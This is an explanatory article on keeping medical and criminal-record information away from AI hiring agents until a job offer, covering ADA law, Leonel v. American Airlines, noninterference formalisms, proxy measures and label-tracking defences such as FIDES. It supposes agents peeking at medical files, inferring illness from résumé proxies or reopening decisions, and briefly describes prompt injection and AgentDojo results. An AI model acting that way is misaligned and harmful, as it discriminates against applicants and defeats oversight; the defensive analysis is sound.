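# Staged Information Barriers in AI Decision Pipelines

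## Staged information barriers and the hiring law they copy

A staged information barrier is a rule that lets certain information reach a decision-maker only after a stated event in the process. That event is called the gate, and the information withheld until then is called the protected information. The most familiar example in the United States is in hiring, where an employer may not ask applicants about disabilities or require a medical exam until it has offered them the job. Similarly, California law requires prosecutors to make an initial charging decision from a police report with racial details removed before they open the full file.

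Lawmakers wrote these rules for human staff, such as recruiters, company nurses and filing clerks, but software now does some of their work. Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, reported that employers use AI agents to score and reject résumés before any person reads them. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps and can take actions such as searching a database or sending an email. When one agent ranks applicants and another reads their medical forms, the employer has to design the system so that information from those forms does not reach the first agent too early. Someone outside the company may also want proof that it did not.

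Hiring is a good place to start because courts and agencies have had more than thirty years to work out the details, including what counts as a question or an offer.

### The parts of a decision pipeline

In a decision pipeline, an AI agent, an ordinary program or a person carries out each of a series of steps that ends in a decision about someone. For example, a company might hire warehouse dispatchers with four agents. A screening agent reads applications, gives a timed online test and ranks the results. A background agent contacts former employers and searches records. An offer agent weighs both reports and sends out offers. A medical agent, which should start work only after an offer, reads a health questionnaire and a doctor's report and judges whether the new hire can do the job safely.

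One of the applicants has epilepsy. Her résumé has an eleven-month gap from when doctors were adjusting her treatment, though it doesn't mention illness. She also applied to the same company two years ago. The barrier is supposed to withhold information about her epilepsy from the first three agents until she has an offer.

Withheld information could still reach an agent by several routes. The model itself, the trained network that turns text into more text, is the least concerning. All four agents may run on the same model, but that alone gives none of them any information about this applicant, because a model does not carry over what it read in one run to the next. It works from the context window, which is all the text in front of it at that moment, including its instructions, the application and the results of earlier steps. Anything in the window can affect the output.

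Tools are the functions an agent can call, such as a records search. Whatever a tool returns also enters the context window, so a background agent with overly broad database access can pull in a medical form it doesn't need. Memory means notes that an agent saves in one session and loads in a later one. If the applicant reached the medical examination stage two years ago, a note from then could still be there, even though the gate was opened lawfully. Agents also send each other messages. If a medical agent still has the old file and marks the new application "hold for review", that mark alone gives the offer agent some information about what the file contains.

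### The sequence in the Americans with Disabilities Act

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), which Congress passed in 1990, sets different rules for medical examinations and disability questions before and after a job offer. These rules are in the *Discrimination* section of the U.S. Code. Before the offer, an employer may ask whether an applicant can do the work, but may not conduct a medical examination or ask whether the applicant has a disability or how severe it is. After the offer, and before the new hire starts, the employer may require a medical examination and make the offer depend on the result. It may do so only if it examines every entering employee, disabled or not, keeps the results in separate, confidential medical files, and uses them only in ways the Act permits.

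The working details come from the *Enforcement Guidance* (1995) of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the Act against private employers. Employers used to ask about medical conditions while they were also taking references and collecting application forms. A rejected applicant then could not tell whether the cause was a disability, a lack of skill or a bad reference. Congress responded by requiring employers to make medical inquiries at a separate time from the rest of the hiring process.

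The EEOC counts a question as disability-related if it is likely to elicit information about a disability. An employer may ask how many Mondays or Fridays someone missed last year outside approved leave, since people miss those days for many reasons, but may not ask how many days they were sick. It may also have applicants lift a thirty-pound box and carry it twenty feet, but if it then takes their blood pressure, the test becomes a medical examination. By this standard, the screening agent could probably ask the dispatcher applicant about the gap on her résumé, since a gap has many possible explanations, but could not ask whether illness caused it.

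Once an employer has made a valid offer, its questions no longer have to relate to the job. It may ask about workers' compensation claims, past sick leave, and mental and physical health in general, but its use of the answers is still tightly limited. If it rejects someone because of a disability, it must show that the reason was job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the reason was safety, it must show a "direct threat", meaning a significant risk of substantial harm that no reasonable accommodation would reduce enough.

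California's version is in the *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025), from the California Civil Rights Council, which writes the state's employment discrimination rules. After making an offer, an employer may learn much more about an applicant's health, but it may withdraw the offer on medical grounds only if the applicant cannot perform the essential duties even with accommodation, or would endanger someone's health or safety. An applicant facing disqualification may submit independent medical opinions before the decision becomes final.

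These rules would be easy to evade if any letter containing the word "offer" opened the gate. The EEOC therefore asks for a "real" offer, meaning that the employer has already evaluated all the non-medical information it could reasonably have obtained beforehand. An offer can still be real without a reference from the applicant's current employer if the applicant doesn't want that employer to hear about the application before there is an offer. A police department may also make fifty offers for twenty-five posts if it can show that about half of them will fall through. Software makes evasion easier, because an offer agent could send a conditional "offer" to every applicant within seconds of the application and so open every gate at once. Those offers would not be real in the EEOC's sense, because nobody would have evaluated anything yet.

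### *Leonel v. American Airlines*

In *Leonel v. American Airlines, Inc.* (2005), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided most of the case on the question of what counts as a real job offer. Walber Leonel, Richard Branton and Vincent Fusco, who all had HIV, had applied to be flight attendants. In 1998 and 1999, each man answered a telephone survey and filled in a written application, and American then flew him to Dallas for a group interview followed by an individual one. Immediately after the interviews, recruiters offered each man a job, conditional on a drug test, a medical examination and a background check, and sent him directly to the company's medical department. There he listed his medications, completed a form covering 56 medical conditions and gave blood. None of the men mentioned HIV. When Fusco asked what the blood was for, a nurse answered "anemia".

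American then ran a complete blood count, which measures the quantity and size of blood cells but does not test for HIV. All three results showed an elevated "mean corpuscular volume", meaning unusually large red cells, and nothing in the men's medical histories explained it. American's medical expert attributed about 38 percent of such readings to a group of drugs that includes HIV medication along with treatments for seizures, cancer and transplants, about 26 percent to alcoholism, and the rest to assorted blood, marrow and liver conditions. The applicants' expert testified that about 99 percent of people with HIV have the elevated reading. HIV therefore predicts the reading almost with certainty, but the reading alone can only raise a suspicion of HIV because it has many other possible causes. American wrote to the men for an explanation, and their doctors disclosed that they had HIV.

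The blood count had served as a proxy, which is what discrimination lawyers call information from which someone can guess a protected fact. Here the guess only had to be good enough to prompt a letter.

The medical department told the recruiting department that the men did not meet its guidelines, citing "nondisclosure", and recruiting withdrew the offers. Its letter accused the applicants of not being candid, and added that the writer had not learned of their "particular situation" because the company adhered strictly to the ADA. American therefore already had a kind of internal barrier, since the recruiters received the medical department's conclusion but, by their own account, were not told of any diagnosis.

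The trial court ruled for American without a trial, and the Ninth Circuit reversed on nearly every claim. Judge Fisher wrote for the court that the offers were not real, because they still depended on a non-medical step, the background check, which covered past employment and criminal history. Courts had reached the same result in Texas and Massachusetts cases where an offer still depended on steps such as a polygraph, an interview or a driving test. A different appeals court had accepted an offer that depended on a series of medical inquiries, because every remaining condition was medical.

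American argued that its order of events let it hire quickly in a competitive market and spared applicants a second trip. The judges were not persuaded. They said the airline could have run the background checks before the trip to Dallas, kept applicants there longer, flown them in twice, or used satellite clinics or the applicants' own doctors. It could also have made an initial offer after the interviews and a second, firm offer after the background check, with only the medical examination remaining.

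The opinion gives two reasons for insisting on the sequence. The first is that it helps applicants tell why an offer was withdrawn. If the offer depended on both a background check and a medical examination, the applicant cannot easily tell which was responsible, and so cannot easily challenge the decision. If only the medical examination remained, the withdrawal points to a medical ground, and the applicant knows what to contest. The second reason is privacy. People with an invisible condition like HIV can face discrimination once others know about it. The sequence lets applicants wait to decide whether to disclose such a condition until they know they will get the job if they are medically able to do it, and those rejected at the interview never have to disclose it.

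American also argued that, even if the medical examinations came early, its recruiters had considered the information in the right order, because they had finished the background checks before the medical verdict reached them. This argument matters the most for software. The court answered that the statutes "regulate the sequence in which employers collect information", and that the order of evaluation does not matter. American had no right to obtain the medical information yet, whether or not it looked at it. The EEOC had taken the same position ten years earlier, when it wrote that an employer may not ask early even if it plans to wait before reading the answers.

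*Leonel* has limits as a precedent. The judges sent the case back to the trial court, where American could still try to prove that it could not reasonably have finished the background checks first, so the opinion does not finally decide that the airline broke the law. By then, none of the three men was suing directly under the ADA. They relied on California's Fair Employment and Housing Act, which incorporates the federal rule, and on the state's unfair competition law. The court also revived their privacy claims over the blood count, which American had run without notice or consent. Still, the passage on collection is a very clear reading of the ADA's text.

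### Access rules and use rules

Suppose the dispatcher company puts the health questionnaire in the initial application to save time. It encrypts the answers on arrival, and only the medical agent has the key, which works only after an offer. The company can verify from its logs that no agent or person opened the file before then. Under *Leonel*, it still breaks the law by asking the health questions in the initial application, before any agent runs, unless it can show that it could not reasonably have done things in the right order.

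An access rule governs when someone may collect or see information, while a use rule governs what that information may influence, whoever has seen it. The ban on medical questions before a job offer is an access rule. The ban on rejecting a qualified person because of a disability is a use rule, and it applies at every stage, including after the offer, when the employer has the medical information.

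Use rules also apply when a decision-maker receives information without asking for it. An applicant may mention a disability while answering a lawful question. The EEOC still treats the question as lawful, but the employer may not reject the applicant because of the disability unless the reason is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the dispatcher applicant had written about her epilepsy in her cover letter, no access rule would have stopped the screening agent from reading it, and only the use rule would have applied.

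A breach of the access rule is easier to prove than a breach of the use rule because it leaves traces that an outsider can look for, such as a dated form with a forbidden question on it. Proving a breach of the use rule requires showing someone's reasons for a decision, which is why the applicants in *Leonel* needed the sequence.

The first reason for the *Leonel* holding is that applicants should be able to tell why they lost the job. A company using an AI pipeline might be able to meet that need even if it collected medical files early, by proving that the offer agent never had them. A recruiter cannot prove the same about their own knowledge. This is some reason to think the holding is too strict for machines, but only if the applicant can verify the proof. It also does not address the second reason, which is privacy. The company would still hold medical history that the applicant gave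 up before anyone had assured her of a job. Encryption would protect the file from some readers, but it would not give her back the choice of whether to disclose it.

A barrier meant to satisfy the ADA has to begin at the intake form and also cover what the agents retrieve from outside sources. An employer may not ask third parties, including former employers and services that sell workers' compensation records, any question that it could not ask the applicant. The background agent therefore cannot ask her last manager how often she was ill. Isolating the agents from one another inside the pipeline is still useful for medical information that is there lawfully or by accident, in the cover letter, the note from two years ago, and the papers that come with a request for accommodation.

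### Why some medical information has to pass early

The screening agent's test is timed, and the applicant's medication slows her reading. Under the ADA, refusing a reasonable accommodation to a qualified applicant with a known limitation is discrimination, unless the accommodation would cause the employer undue hardship. She is therefore entitled to ask for extra time, but she has to reveal something about her limitation to do so. If the need is not obvious, the employer may request reasonable documentation, such as a letter from her doctor about the disability and the limits it imposes. That letter legally enters the pipeline before the offer. The Mid-Atlantic ADA Center's *Employment* page gives two examples of the same exception, a deaf applicant who needs an interpreter for the interview and an applicant with low vision who needs larger text in a computer test.

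A barrier made only of stages cannot handle that letter. If the barrier keeps the letter out until the gate, the applicant takes an unfair test, but if it lets the letter in earlier, the agent that ranks her can read her diagnosis. The barrier also needs roles, so that at any given stage some participants may read the document and others may not. The EEOC already applies this approach to human offices, where employers may share medical information only with people in the hiring process who need it. Someone who only evaluates references may not need it, and in that case should not have access.

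The obvious change to the dispatcher pipeline is to add a fifth participant, an agent or a person in human resources, who handles accommodations and has no part in the ranking. That participant reads the doctor's letter and tells the testing program to allow 50 percent more time. The screening agent receives the score but should not receive an "extra time" label, because the label would reveal much of what the letter did. The EEOC relied on the same inference when it barred employers from asking applicants in general whether they will need accommodation on the job, since for the most part only people with disabilities need one.

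An applicant who needs an accommodation will naturally tell the screening agent they are talking to. This puts protected information in the context window of the one participant that should not have it, even though no one has done anything wrong, and the employer is legally bound to act on it. In *The Americans with Disabilities Act and the Use of Software, Algorithms* (2022), the EEOC explained that an applicant does not have to use the phrase "reasonable accommodation" or mention the ADA. Telling the employer that a medical condition may make a test difficult is enough. Telling the employer's software vendor also counts, and the employer is likely responsible for a refusal even if the vendor never passed the message on.

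The agent's follow-up questions need care too. In one example from the 1995 guidance, an applicant for a receptionist's job mentions that she has diabetes and will need breaks to take medication. The employer may ask how often she will need the breaks and how long they must be, but may not ask about the diabetes. A conversational agent with a general instruction to be thorough could break this rule in its second message.

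After the offer, access to medical information still depends on a person's role. A supervisor may learn what work restrictions and accommodations a new employee needs, first-aid staff may learn of a condition that might require emergency treatment, and government investigators may see what is relevant to compliance. None of them may see the rest of the medical file. An employer may even collect disability information before the offer for an affirmative action program, if answering is voluntary and the answers go on a form separate from the application.

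### Criminal records and genetic information

Under the California Civil Rights Council's rules, most employers may not inquire into or consider an applicant's criminal history until they have made a conditional offer. The ban expressly covers internet searches and automated systems, so it would cover an AI agent that searches the web for background checks. If an applicant brings up a conviction unprompted, the employer still may not consider it before the offer. The rules have exceptions, including jobs for which the law requires a check. Even after the offer, employers may not consider some items, such as most arrests that did not lead to a conviction and convictions that a court has sealed.

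This rule is hard to reconcile with *Leonel*, which treats a criminal check as one of the non-medical steps that an employer should finish *before* the offer that allows medical inquiries. A California employer could try arguing that it could not reasonably have run a check that state law forbade. It can avoid needing that argument by making two offers. The first opens the criminal record, and the second, made once that check is complete, opens the medical file. The Ninth Circuit suggested the same two-round scheme to American in 2005. In the running example, the offer agent would then act twice, and the pipeline would have to record *which* offer it had made, because the first offer comes too early to open the medical file.

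The rule for genetic information is the simplest variant, because for most purposes employers may not obtain it at any stage of hiring. California forbids employers to test for a genetic characteristic or acquire genetic information, before or after a job offer, unless the federal Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 authorizes it.

### AI hiring tools and the law in late 2026

The EEOC applied the medical rule directly to software in its 2022 document. It wrote that an employer might violate the ADA if, before a conditional offer, it used a tool that asked questions likely to elicit information about a disability or that sought information about an applicant's physical or mental impairments. This could be a violation even if the applicant had no disability. The agency also wrote that a tool that "could be used to identify an applicant's medical conditions" would break the rule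 if the employer administered it before the offer. It did not consider a personality test that asks whether friends describe the applicant as "generally optimistic" to be a disability inquiry, even though the answer may have some relation to certain diagnoses.

These two statements are hard to reconcile when the tool is a general language model. Such a model can guess at someone's health from a gap in a résumé or from volunteer work for an epilepsy charity. Read literally, the phrase about tools that "could be used" to identify conditions would cover nearly every model that reads applications. The optimism example suggests a narrower test, which is whether the employer's questions and instructions are likely to draw out medical information. The narrower reading seems better, because a human recruiter can also guess from a résumé, and nobody thinks that makes reading résumés a medical examination.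 The EEOC's own examples in 2022 were résumé scanners, chatbots with preset requirements, video interview software and test games, which have much more fixed purposes than a language model.

Applicants still have some legal recourse under the narrow reading. If someone with major depression answers the optimism questions negatively and loses the job over it, the test may have unlawfully "screened out" a person who could do the work. The agency's second example, which is close to the dispatcher's case, is a chatbot that rejects everyone with a significant gap in employment, including an applicant who had stopped working for medical treatment. Such claims rest on the use rule, and violations of that rule are hard to prove.

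The EEOC's May 2022 guidance is no longer on the agency's website. Cullen (2025), in *AI Guidance About-Face Shouldn't Alter Employers' Approach*, reported that the EEOC removed its AI material on January 27, 2025, after President Trump ordered a review of the previous administration's AI policies. The law firm Cooley's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2025) lists the May 2022 guidance among the removed items. One page on AI and the ADA is still online, but the National Law Review found in 2026 that its link to the guidance led to an error message.

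The removal of the 2022 document in 2025 appears to have changed the law very little. The document described itself as an application of existing principles without the force of law, and an agency cannot repeal a statute by withdrawing guidance. Lockinger and Matsuo (2025), in *How Employers Should Reshape AI Use As Laws Evolve*, warned employers against treating the removal as a safe harbor, because the ADA remains enforceable. The 1995 guidance, with its rule against early collection, is still in place. So is the Department of Justice's *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and Disability Discrimination in Hiring*, which covers state and local government employers. It is also nonbinding, but it tells employers not to seek medical or disability-related information unlawfully through hiring technology, and refers readers to the 1995 guidance for details. Employers and applicants did lose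 the clearest federal explanation of how the existing rule applies to hiring software.

California has gone the furthest in writing the sequence into rules for automated tools. In *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025), the California Civil Rights Council announced regulations that took effect on October 1, 2025. Under them a medical inquiry includes one that an employer makes through an automated system, and a puzzle or game can count if it is likely to elicit information about a disability. The rule text from the California Civil Rights Council also defines a bona fide offer in nearly the words of *Leonel*. It defines a "proxy" as a characteristic closely correlated with a protected one. And it defines an "agent" as any person who exercises a hiring function on the employer's behalf, including through an automated system,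 which brings in software vendors. (An "agent" in that legal sense is a person or a company. The AI agents in the running example are the automated system.)

Other states have regulated AI in hiring without adopting a medical sequence of this kind for the software. Illinois's law on AI in employment took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the AI Law Tracker. A Texas law that took effect the same day makes liability depend on intent and imposes few requirements on private employers, as Lockinger and Matsuo describe it. Colorado repealed its 2024 AI Act before it took effect and replaced it with a narrower statute on May 14, 2026, according to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026).

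The new Colorado statute applies from January 1, 2027, the same day as California's privacy rules on automated decisions. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares the two. Colorado employers will have to give notice that they use an automated decision system, explain its role after an adverse decision, and tell people who ask how to correct wrong data. California's rules apply only to larger or data-heavy businesses whose systems decide without meaningful human involvement. Those businesses will have to let people opt out or appeal to a human reviewer, with some exceptions for hiring tools. An applicant could use either set of rights to learn that software contributed to her rejection, but neither state's rules require her medical file to be withheld from the software until a set stage of the process.

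Colorado's implementing rules, which the attorney general adopted on November 19, 2026, rest on reasoning close to that of an access rule. If a system produces a score or recommendation about a person, and the employer reviews it before or during the decision, the state presumes that it materially influenced the outcome (quoted in Staney, 2026, *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*). The employer can rebut this presumption with evidence about who decided and what else they considered. The rule concerns what a person sees of a machine's output, whereas the ADA barrier concerns what the decision-maker sees of a person's health. But once someone has seen a piece of information, it is very hard to show that it made no difference, so the law puts the burden on whoever arranged for them to see it. It is uncertain how strictly Colorado will enforce the rule at first. *Comments on the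 Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, notes that the attorney general has promised to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations", and complains that the promise is not binding.

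## What it means, formally, for a barrier to hold

Showing that a medical file made no difference to a decision requires a definition of "no difference". Computer security researchers have had a suitable one since the 1980s, called noninterference, which means that changing the protected information changes nothing an observer can see.

### Noninterference

Divide the information about the dispatcher applicant into two parts. The permitted file, x, contains her application, test answers and references. The medical record, m, contains whatever the barrier should withhold. The barrier holds if, for any permitted file x and any two medical records m and m′, everything the system outputs before the gate has the same probability distribution:

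Pr(O = o | x, m) = Pr(O = o | x, m′) for every possible output o

O covers every score, search and message between agents up to the gate, and whether the applicant gets an offer. For the barrier to hold, her chance of each possible score must stay the same if someone swaps her record for one without epilepsy. The "hold for review" mark from the earlier example breaks this condition. It contains no medical terms, but the agent would not have attached it if the old file had been different.

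The definition uses probabilities because a language model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs. For a deterministic program, it is enough to require that the output stay the same when only the secret changes. Teuber and Beckert (2023), in *An Information-Flow Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness*, use this simpler form for protected traits such as race and age, and note that it also covers a randomized program if the random numbers count as one more permitted input. *PACE* (2026), which is about language-model agents that use tools, compares probability distributions. It also points out that if fixed code uses only inputs that a model chose independently of the secret, the code's output is independent of the secret too. This applies to scoring formulas.

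Some definitions consider only which outputs are possible. *Violet* (Ascari, D'Osualdo and colleagues, 2026) defines independence to mean that learning the public output does not rule out any value of the secret. This is too weak for hiring. Suppose an agent rejects 5 percent of applicants with a clean medical record and 60 percent of otherwise identical applicants with epilepsy. Both outcomes are possible with either record, so the agent satisfies this definition even though it discriminates.

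Noninterference allows a system to hold protected information. In Germany, employers deduct both wage tax and church tax from salaries, and the government's program for calculating them takes the employee's religion as an input. Teuber and Beckert checked whether a programming error could let religion affect the wage tax. The program has 35 inputs, 21 of which can be any integer, so nobody could test every combination. They instead used an automated tool, which proved that religion had no influence on the wage tax in the code for 2015 through 2023. An employer that collected medical forms with the application and never used them would pass the same kind of check but still break the law under *Leonel*, because noninterference is closer to a use rule than to an access rule.

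What the definition rules out also depends heavily on where the engineers draw the line between x and m. If they count the agent's two-year-old memory note as part of the permitted file, the agent can react to it freely without violating the definition, so the note belongs in m. A cover letter that mentions epilepsy has to be split, with the medical sentence in m and the rest in x.

The doctor's letter asking for extra test time is a harder case, because the employer has to act on it before the gate. Strict noninterference would forbid that. Teuber and Beckert describe a weaker condition that requires equal treatment only within stated categories. Here, the testing program would have to behave identically for any two letters that justify the same amount of extra time. This exception should apply only to the testing program. If it also covered the ranking, an agent could mark down everyone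 who had 50 percent more time and still comply.

### Why a single log cannot prove it

Noninterference is a claim about how runs compare with each other, which computer scientists call a hyperproperty. The log of one run can expose an obvious breach, such as a message quoting the applicant's diagnosis, but it cannot show that the barrier held. Even if the log shows that she scored 71 and that no message mentioned her health, she might have scored 78 with a different medical record. For a language model, even two runs are too few because their scores may differ by chance, so paired tests have to run each file many times.

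Broberg, van Delft and Sands (2015), in *The Anatomy and Facets of Dynamic Policies*, argue that comparing two runs is an unnatural way to define security, because people care about how much an observer can deduce from the one run they see. They consider the comparison mainly useful for proofs. Balliu, Dam and Le Guernic (2011), in *Epistemic Temporal Logic for Information Flow Security*, proved that the two definitions agree for a simple programming language. The definition based on deduction is probably easier to explain to an applicant or a judge, but a single log still can't show that the barrier held, because what an observer can deduce from a score of 71 depends on what the system would have output for other medical records.

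### Adding the job offer

A staged barrier must eventually open, which plain noninterference does not allow. Security researchers call the authorized release of protected data declassification. Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, sort release policies by what they release, who controls the release, where in the system it happens and when. The "when" dimension includes rules that tie a release to another event, such as handing over a software key only after the buyer has paid.

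Stephen Chong and Andrew Myers designed policies of this kind in 2004. Each piece of data has a label that gives its current level of secrecy, a condition, and the level it may move to once the condition is true. Hicks, Swamy and Tsang (2007), in *Toward Specifying and Validating Cross-Domain Policies*, give the example of a document that stays secret until 2010 and then becomes unclassified. Chong and Myers proved that programs that pass their checks satisfy "noninterference until" the conditions are met. For the dispatcher job, the label on the medical file would be "withheld, until a firm offer, then open to the medical agent". In California, the criminal record would have its own label, whose condition is the first, conditional offer.

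The check has to account for the order of events. Ascari and colleagues show why with a small program that is allowed to release the last two bits of a secret number and also prints whether the number is odd or even. Printing after the release reveals nothing new, but printing before it leaks information the program did not yet have permission to reveal. A check at the end of the run accepts both versions, because by then the release has happened either way. They therefore require the condition to hold at every point in the log. An auditor who looked only at completed hires would miss the same kind of leak, because by then every medical file is lawfully open.

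The gate can also leak information. If an agent peeks at medical files and makes offers only to healthy people, each file still opens after an offer, as the label requires, but the offers reveal who is healthy, so O has to include the offer. Hicks and colleagues describe a related property for systems whose security policy changes while they run. It requires, among other things, that the change itself not leak information.

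"Noninterference until" puts few limits on what a program does after the release. Sabelfeld and Sands give the example of a program that checks a password, releases the result as permitted, and then leaks a different secret. The condition alone allows this, because it covers a run only up to the last declared release. Chong and Myers's own version rejects the program with a separate check on the code. In hiring, the equivalent would be a screening agent that learns of the applicant's epilepsy after the offer, lowers their test score and withdraws the offer for "weak results".

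A hiring barrier must therefore also prevent information released later from reopening an earlier decision. One way to formalize this is to let N be all the non-medical judgments about an applicant, whenever the system makes or revises them, and to require that N have the same distribution for m and m′ even after the gate. The medical record may then affect the outcome only through a separate medical verdict. If the company withdraws the offer while N is unchanged, the reason must be medical, and the Ninth Circuit wanted applicants to be able to tell when that was the case.

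Agents could easily break the requirement by passing information along. The medical agent may read the file and later send messages to the offer agent, so a diagnosis could reach the offer agent in two permitted steps. Broberg and colleagues call this a time-transitive flow and find that some security definitions allow it while others do not. One of their examples of an insecure flow starts with patient data that a hospital received with permission. A hiring barrier should forbid such flows, except for the verdict itself. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes software for running agents in which each release of highly sensitive data covers one recipient and one delivery, and does not change the data's sensitivity labels. Opening a file to the medical agent in this way would not open it to anyone else. Some researchers build such controls into programming languages for agents, as in *The LLMbda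 Calculus* (2026).

### What the permitted file gives away

A system can satisfy all of this perfectly and still guess the protected fact from x. Suppose 10 percent of applicants have a certain health condition. A year-long employment gap appears in 40 percent of their résumés and in 10 percent of everyone else's. Out of 1,000 applicants, 100 have the condition, and 40 of them have the gap. Of the other 900, 90 have the gap. So 40 of the 130 applicants with the gap have the condition, and for an agent that sees the gap, the probability of the condition rises from 10 percent to about 31 percent.

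An agent that rejects everyone with a résumé gap turns away 40 percent of the applicants with the condition and 10 percent of the rest. It still satisfies noninterference, because for any given résumé, the medical record doesn't affect the decision. Teuber and Beckert proved that noninterference guarantees equal outcomes across groups when the permitted information is statistically independent of the protected trait, but résumés are not independent of health.

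The standard measure of how much x reveals is mutual information, the average amount by which seeing x reduces uncertainty about m:

I(M; X) = H(M) − H(M | X)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Before anyone sees the résumé, uncertainty about the condition is roughly 0.469 bits. Knowing whether there is a gap lowers this to about 0.431 bits on average, so the gap reveals about 0.038 bits.

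In these terms, noninterference means that the output reveals nothing about m beyond what x reveals. The output therefore cannot carry more information about m than x does, and the same reasoning helps bound leaks along a chain of agents. The barrier limits the leak to what the permitted file contains, and only redacting the file can lower that limit.

The figure of 0.038 bits is an average over all applicants, so it can hide a large change for a few of them. For the 870 applicants without a gap, the probability of having the condition falls from 10 percent to 7 percent, while for the 130 with a gap it triples. Other measures can be even more misleading. Security researchers sometimes measure how often an observer would guess the secret correctly in one try. Here the best guess is "no condition" for every applicant, with or without a gap, so an observer is correct for 90 percent of applicants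 whether or not they see the résumés, and the measure registers no leak. Teuber and Beckert noticed the same flaw when one group is much larger than the other, and their remedy is to calculate as if the groups were equal in size. Seeing the gap then raises the observer's success rate from 50 to 65 percent.

Clues also add up. Suppose the résumé lists volunteer work that, like the gap, is four times as common among people with the condition, and that the two clues are otherwise unrelated. Someone with both has about a 64 percent chance of having the condition. A language model reads the whole application at once, so it could infer more than any single line reveals.

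### Definitions that restrict proxies

Another approach forbids the guess itself. In *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues define a program as having proxy use of a protected trait if some intermediate result in its computation is strongly associated with the trait and affects the final output. A companion paper, *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), applies the same definition to privacy.

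The association has to run both ways, so that the intermediate result predicts the trait and the trait predicts the result. Without this requirement, almost any detailed input would count as a proxy. For example, a full zip code may predict race, but a bank might use it only to identify areas whose racial mix is the same as elsewhere.

Datta and colleagues look inside the program because its outcomes don't always show what it is doing. In one example, a bank uses zip codes to work out who is probably white and offers those people loans. It also makes offers to people who have shown little interest in borrowing and will probably decline. The offers then show no association with race, though the bank is still acting on a guess about race. They also prove that no definition based purely on a model's input-output behavior can satisfy four reasonable requirements at once.

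The strict version covers only perfect proxies, so it would not cover the employment gap. The graded version sets one threshold for association and another for influence. Association is mutual information rescaled to run from 0 (independent) to 1 (a perfect proxy), and the gap scores about 0.04. Influence is the chance that the decision changes when the intermediate result is replaced with a randomly chosen person's. This chance is about 23 percent for an agent that rejects on the gap alone. A person then judges whether each proxy use is acceptable, since business necessity can excuse some of them.

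The two definitions treat the dispatcher company's screening agent differently:

| What the agent does | Noninterference | Graded proxy use, if the influence is large enough |
|---|---|---|
| Deducts points for the gap because the job needs recent experience | Permits | Flags if the association threshold is about 0.04 or lower |
| Infers the condition when it sees both the gap and the volunteer work, and deducts points | Permits | Flags if the association threshold is about 0.05 or lower |
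| Reads the medical record and deducts points for the condition | Forbids | Flags |
| Reads the medical record, but its output would be the same whatever the record said | Permits | Does not flag, because there is no influence |

The second row is worrying because an agent that deliberately guesses at illness complies fully with noninterference, and its proxy score is close to that of an agent with an ordinary interest in recent experience. The score stays low because only 25 in 1,000 applicants have both clues, even though most of those 25 have the condition. For rare conditions, a threshold low enough to catch the guess would also flag many harmless uses of a résumé, so detection would depend mostly on the person reviewing the flagged cases.

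The proxy definition is also hard to apply to a language model. The detection method from Datta and colleagues searches a program's text piece by piece, which works for decision trees and regression formulas. A language model's weights don't divide into readable pieces. A company could still apply the method to what its agents write down, such as interim scores and notes to each other, but the method would miss any guess an agent didn't write down.

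Correcting for a proxy can even require the protected information. Teuber and Beckert use an invented example in which an insurer wants to charge aggressive drivers more but can observe only engine power, which depends on both aggressiveness and gender. If the insurer knows the driver's gender, it can subtract gender's effect on engine power and recover aggressiveness exactly. If it ignores gender, it still charges some people more because of their gender. A screening agent behind a medical barrier is in the same position as the insurer that ignores gender. The detection method also requires data on who has the protected trait. To check its screening agent for health proxies, the company would need medical information about at least some applicants, held by someone with no part in the ranking.

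## Systems that enforce a barrier outside the model

An ordinary program placed between a model and its tools can enforce an information barrier. The program tracks what the model has read and blocks any tool call that would break a rule. This is stricter than telling a screening agent to ignore medical information, because that instruction is only more text in the context window and the model may not follow it. These systems can withhold a medical file, although researchers developed most of them to stop prompt injection, an attack in which something the agent reads, such as an email, contains instructions that the agent then follows.

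### Labels that follow the data

Label tracking, which security researchers call information-flow control, attaches a sensitivity mark to data and to everything derived from it. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* breaks it into three steps. The program labels each piece of data as it reaches the agent, for example with a list of who may read it. When the agent produces something new, the program combines the labels of everything that went into it. Before each tool call, the program checks the labels against the data's destination, then allows the call, blocks it or refers it to a person.

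In Microsoft's example, Alex asks an agent to answer some email, including a message from Priya that previews the quarterly sales figures and one from Marco, who is curious about the figures but not allowed to see them yet. Alex and Priya may read the first message, and Alex and Marco may read the second. Only Alex may read both messages, so the agent cannot send Marco a reply written after reading both unless someone approves it. If Priya had copied Marco on her message, the reply could go out without approval.

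In the dispatcher pipeline, all the agents may read the application, but only the accommodations handler may read the doctor's letter. Anything the handler writes after reading both therefore has to stay with the handler, even if the text doesn't mention the applicant's health. The program can't reliably tell which inputs affected a model's output, so it treats the output as if all of them did.

This assumption makes label tracking safe but also causes its main practical problem. Each new item can shorten the list of permitted readers but never lengthen it. Once the handler has read one doctor's letter, everything it writes in that session carries the medical label, including a note telling the screening agent that another applicant wants to reschedule.

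Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, measured how label checks affect an agent's ability to complete tasks. They used AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks that can include planted malicious instructions. A plain agent running on GPT-4o completed 98.8 percent of the banking tasks without label checks and 37.5 percent with them. On the Slack tasks, its completion rate fell from 93.3 to 20 percent. The rate barely fell on the travel tasks, because the rules let most travel tools run even after the agent had read untrusted text.

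### FIDES: hidden variables and a second model

FIDES, a system built by Costa and colleagues, recovers some of this loss by keeping restricted data out of the main model's context. When a tool returns something that would tighten the label, the program stores it in its own memory and shows the model only a name, such as `#read_emails_0`. The model can use that name in a later tool call, and the program substitutes the real contents and checks their label. The accommodations handler could file a doctor's letter this way without reading it.

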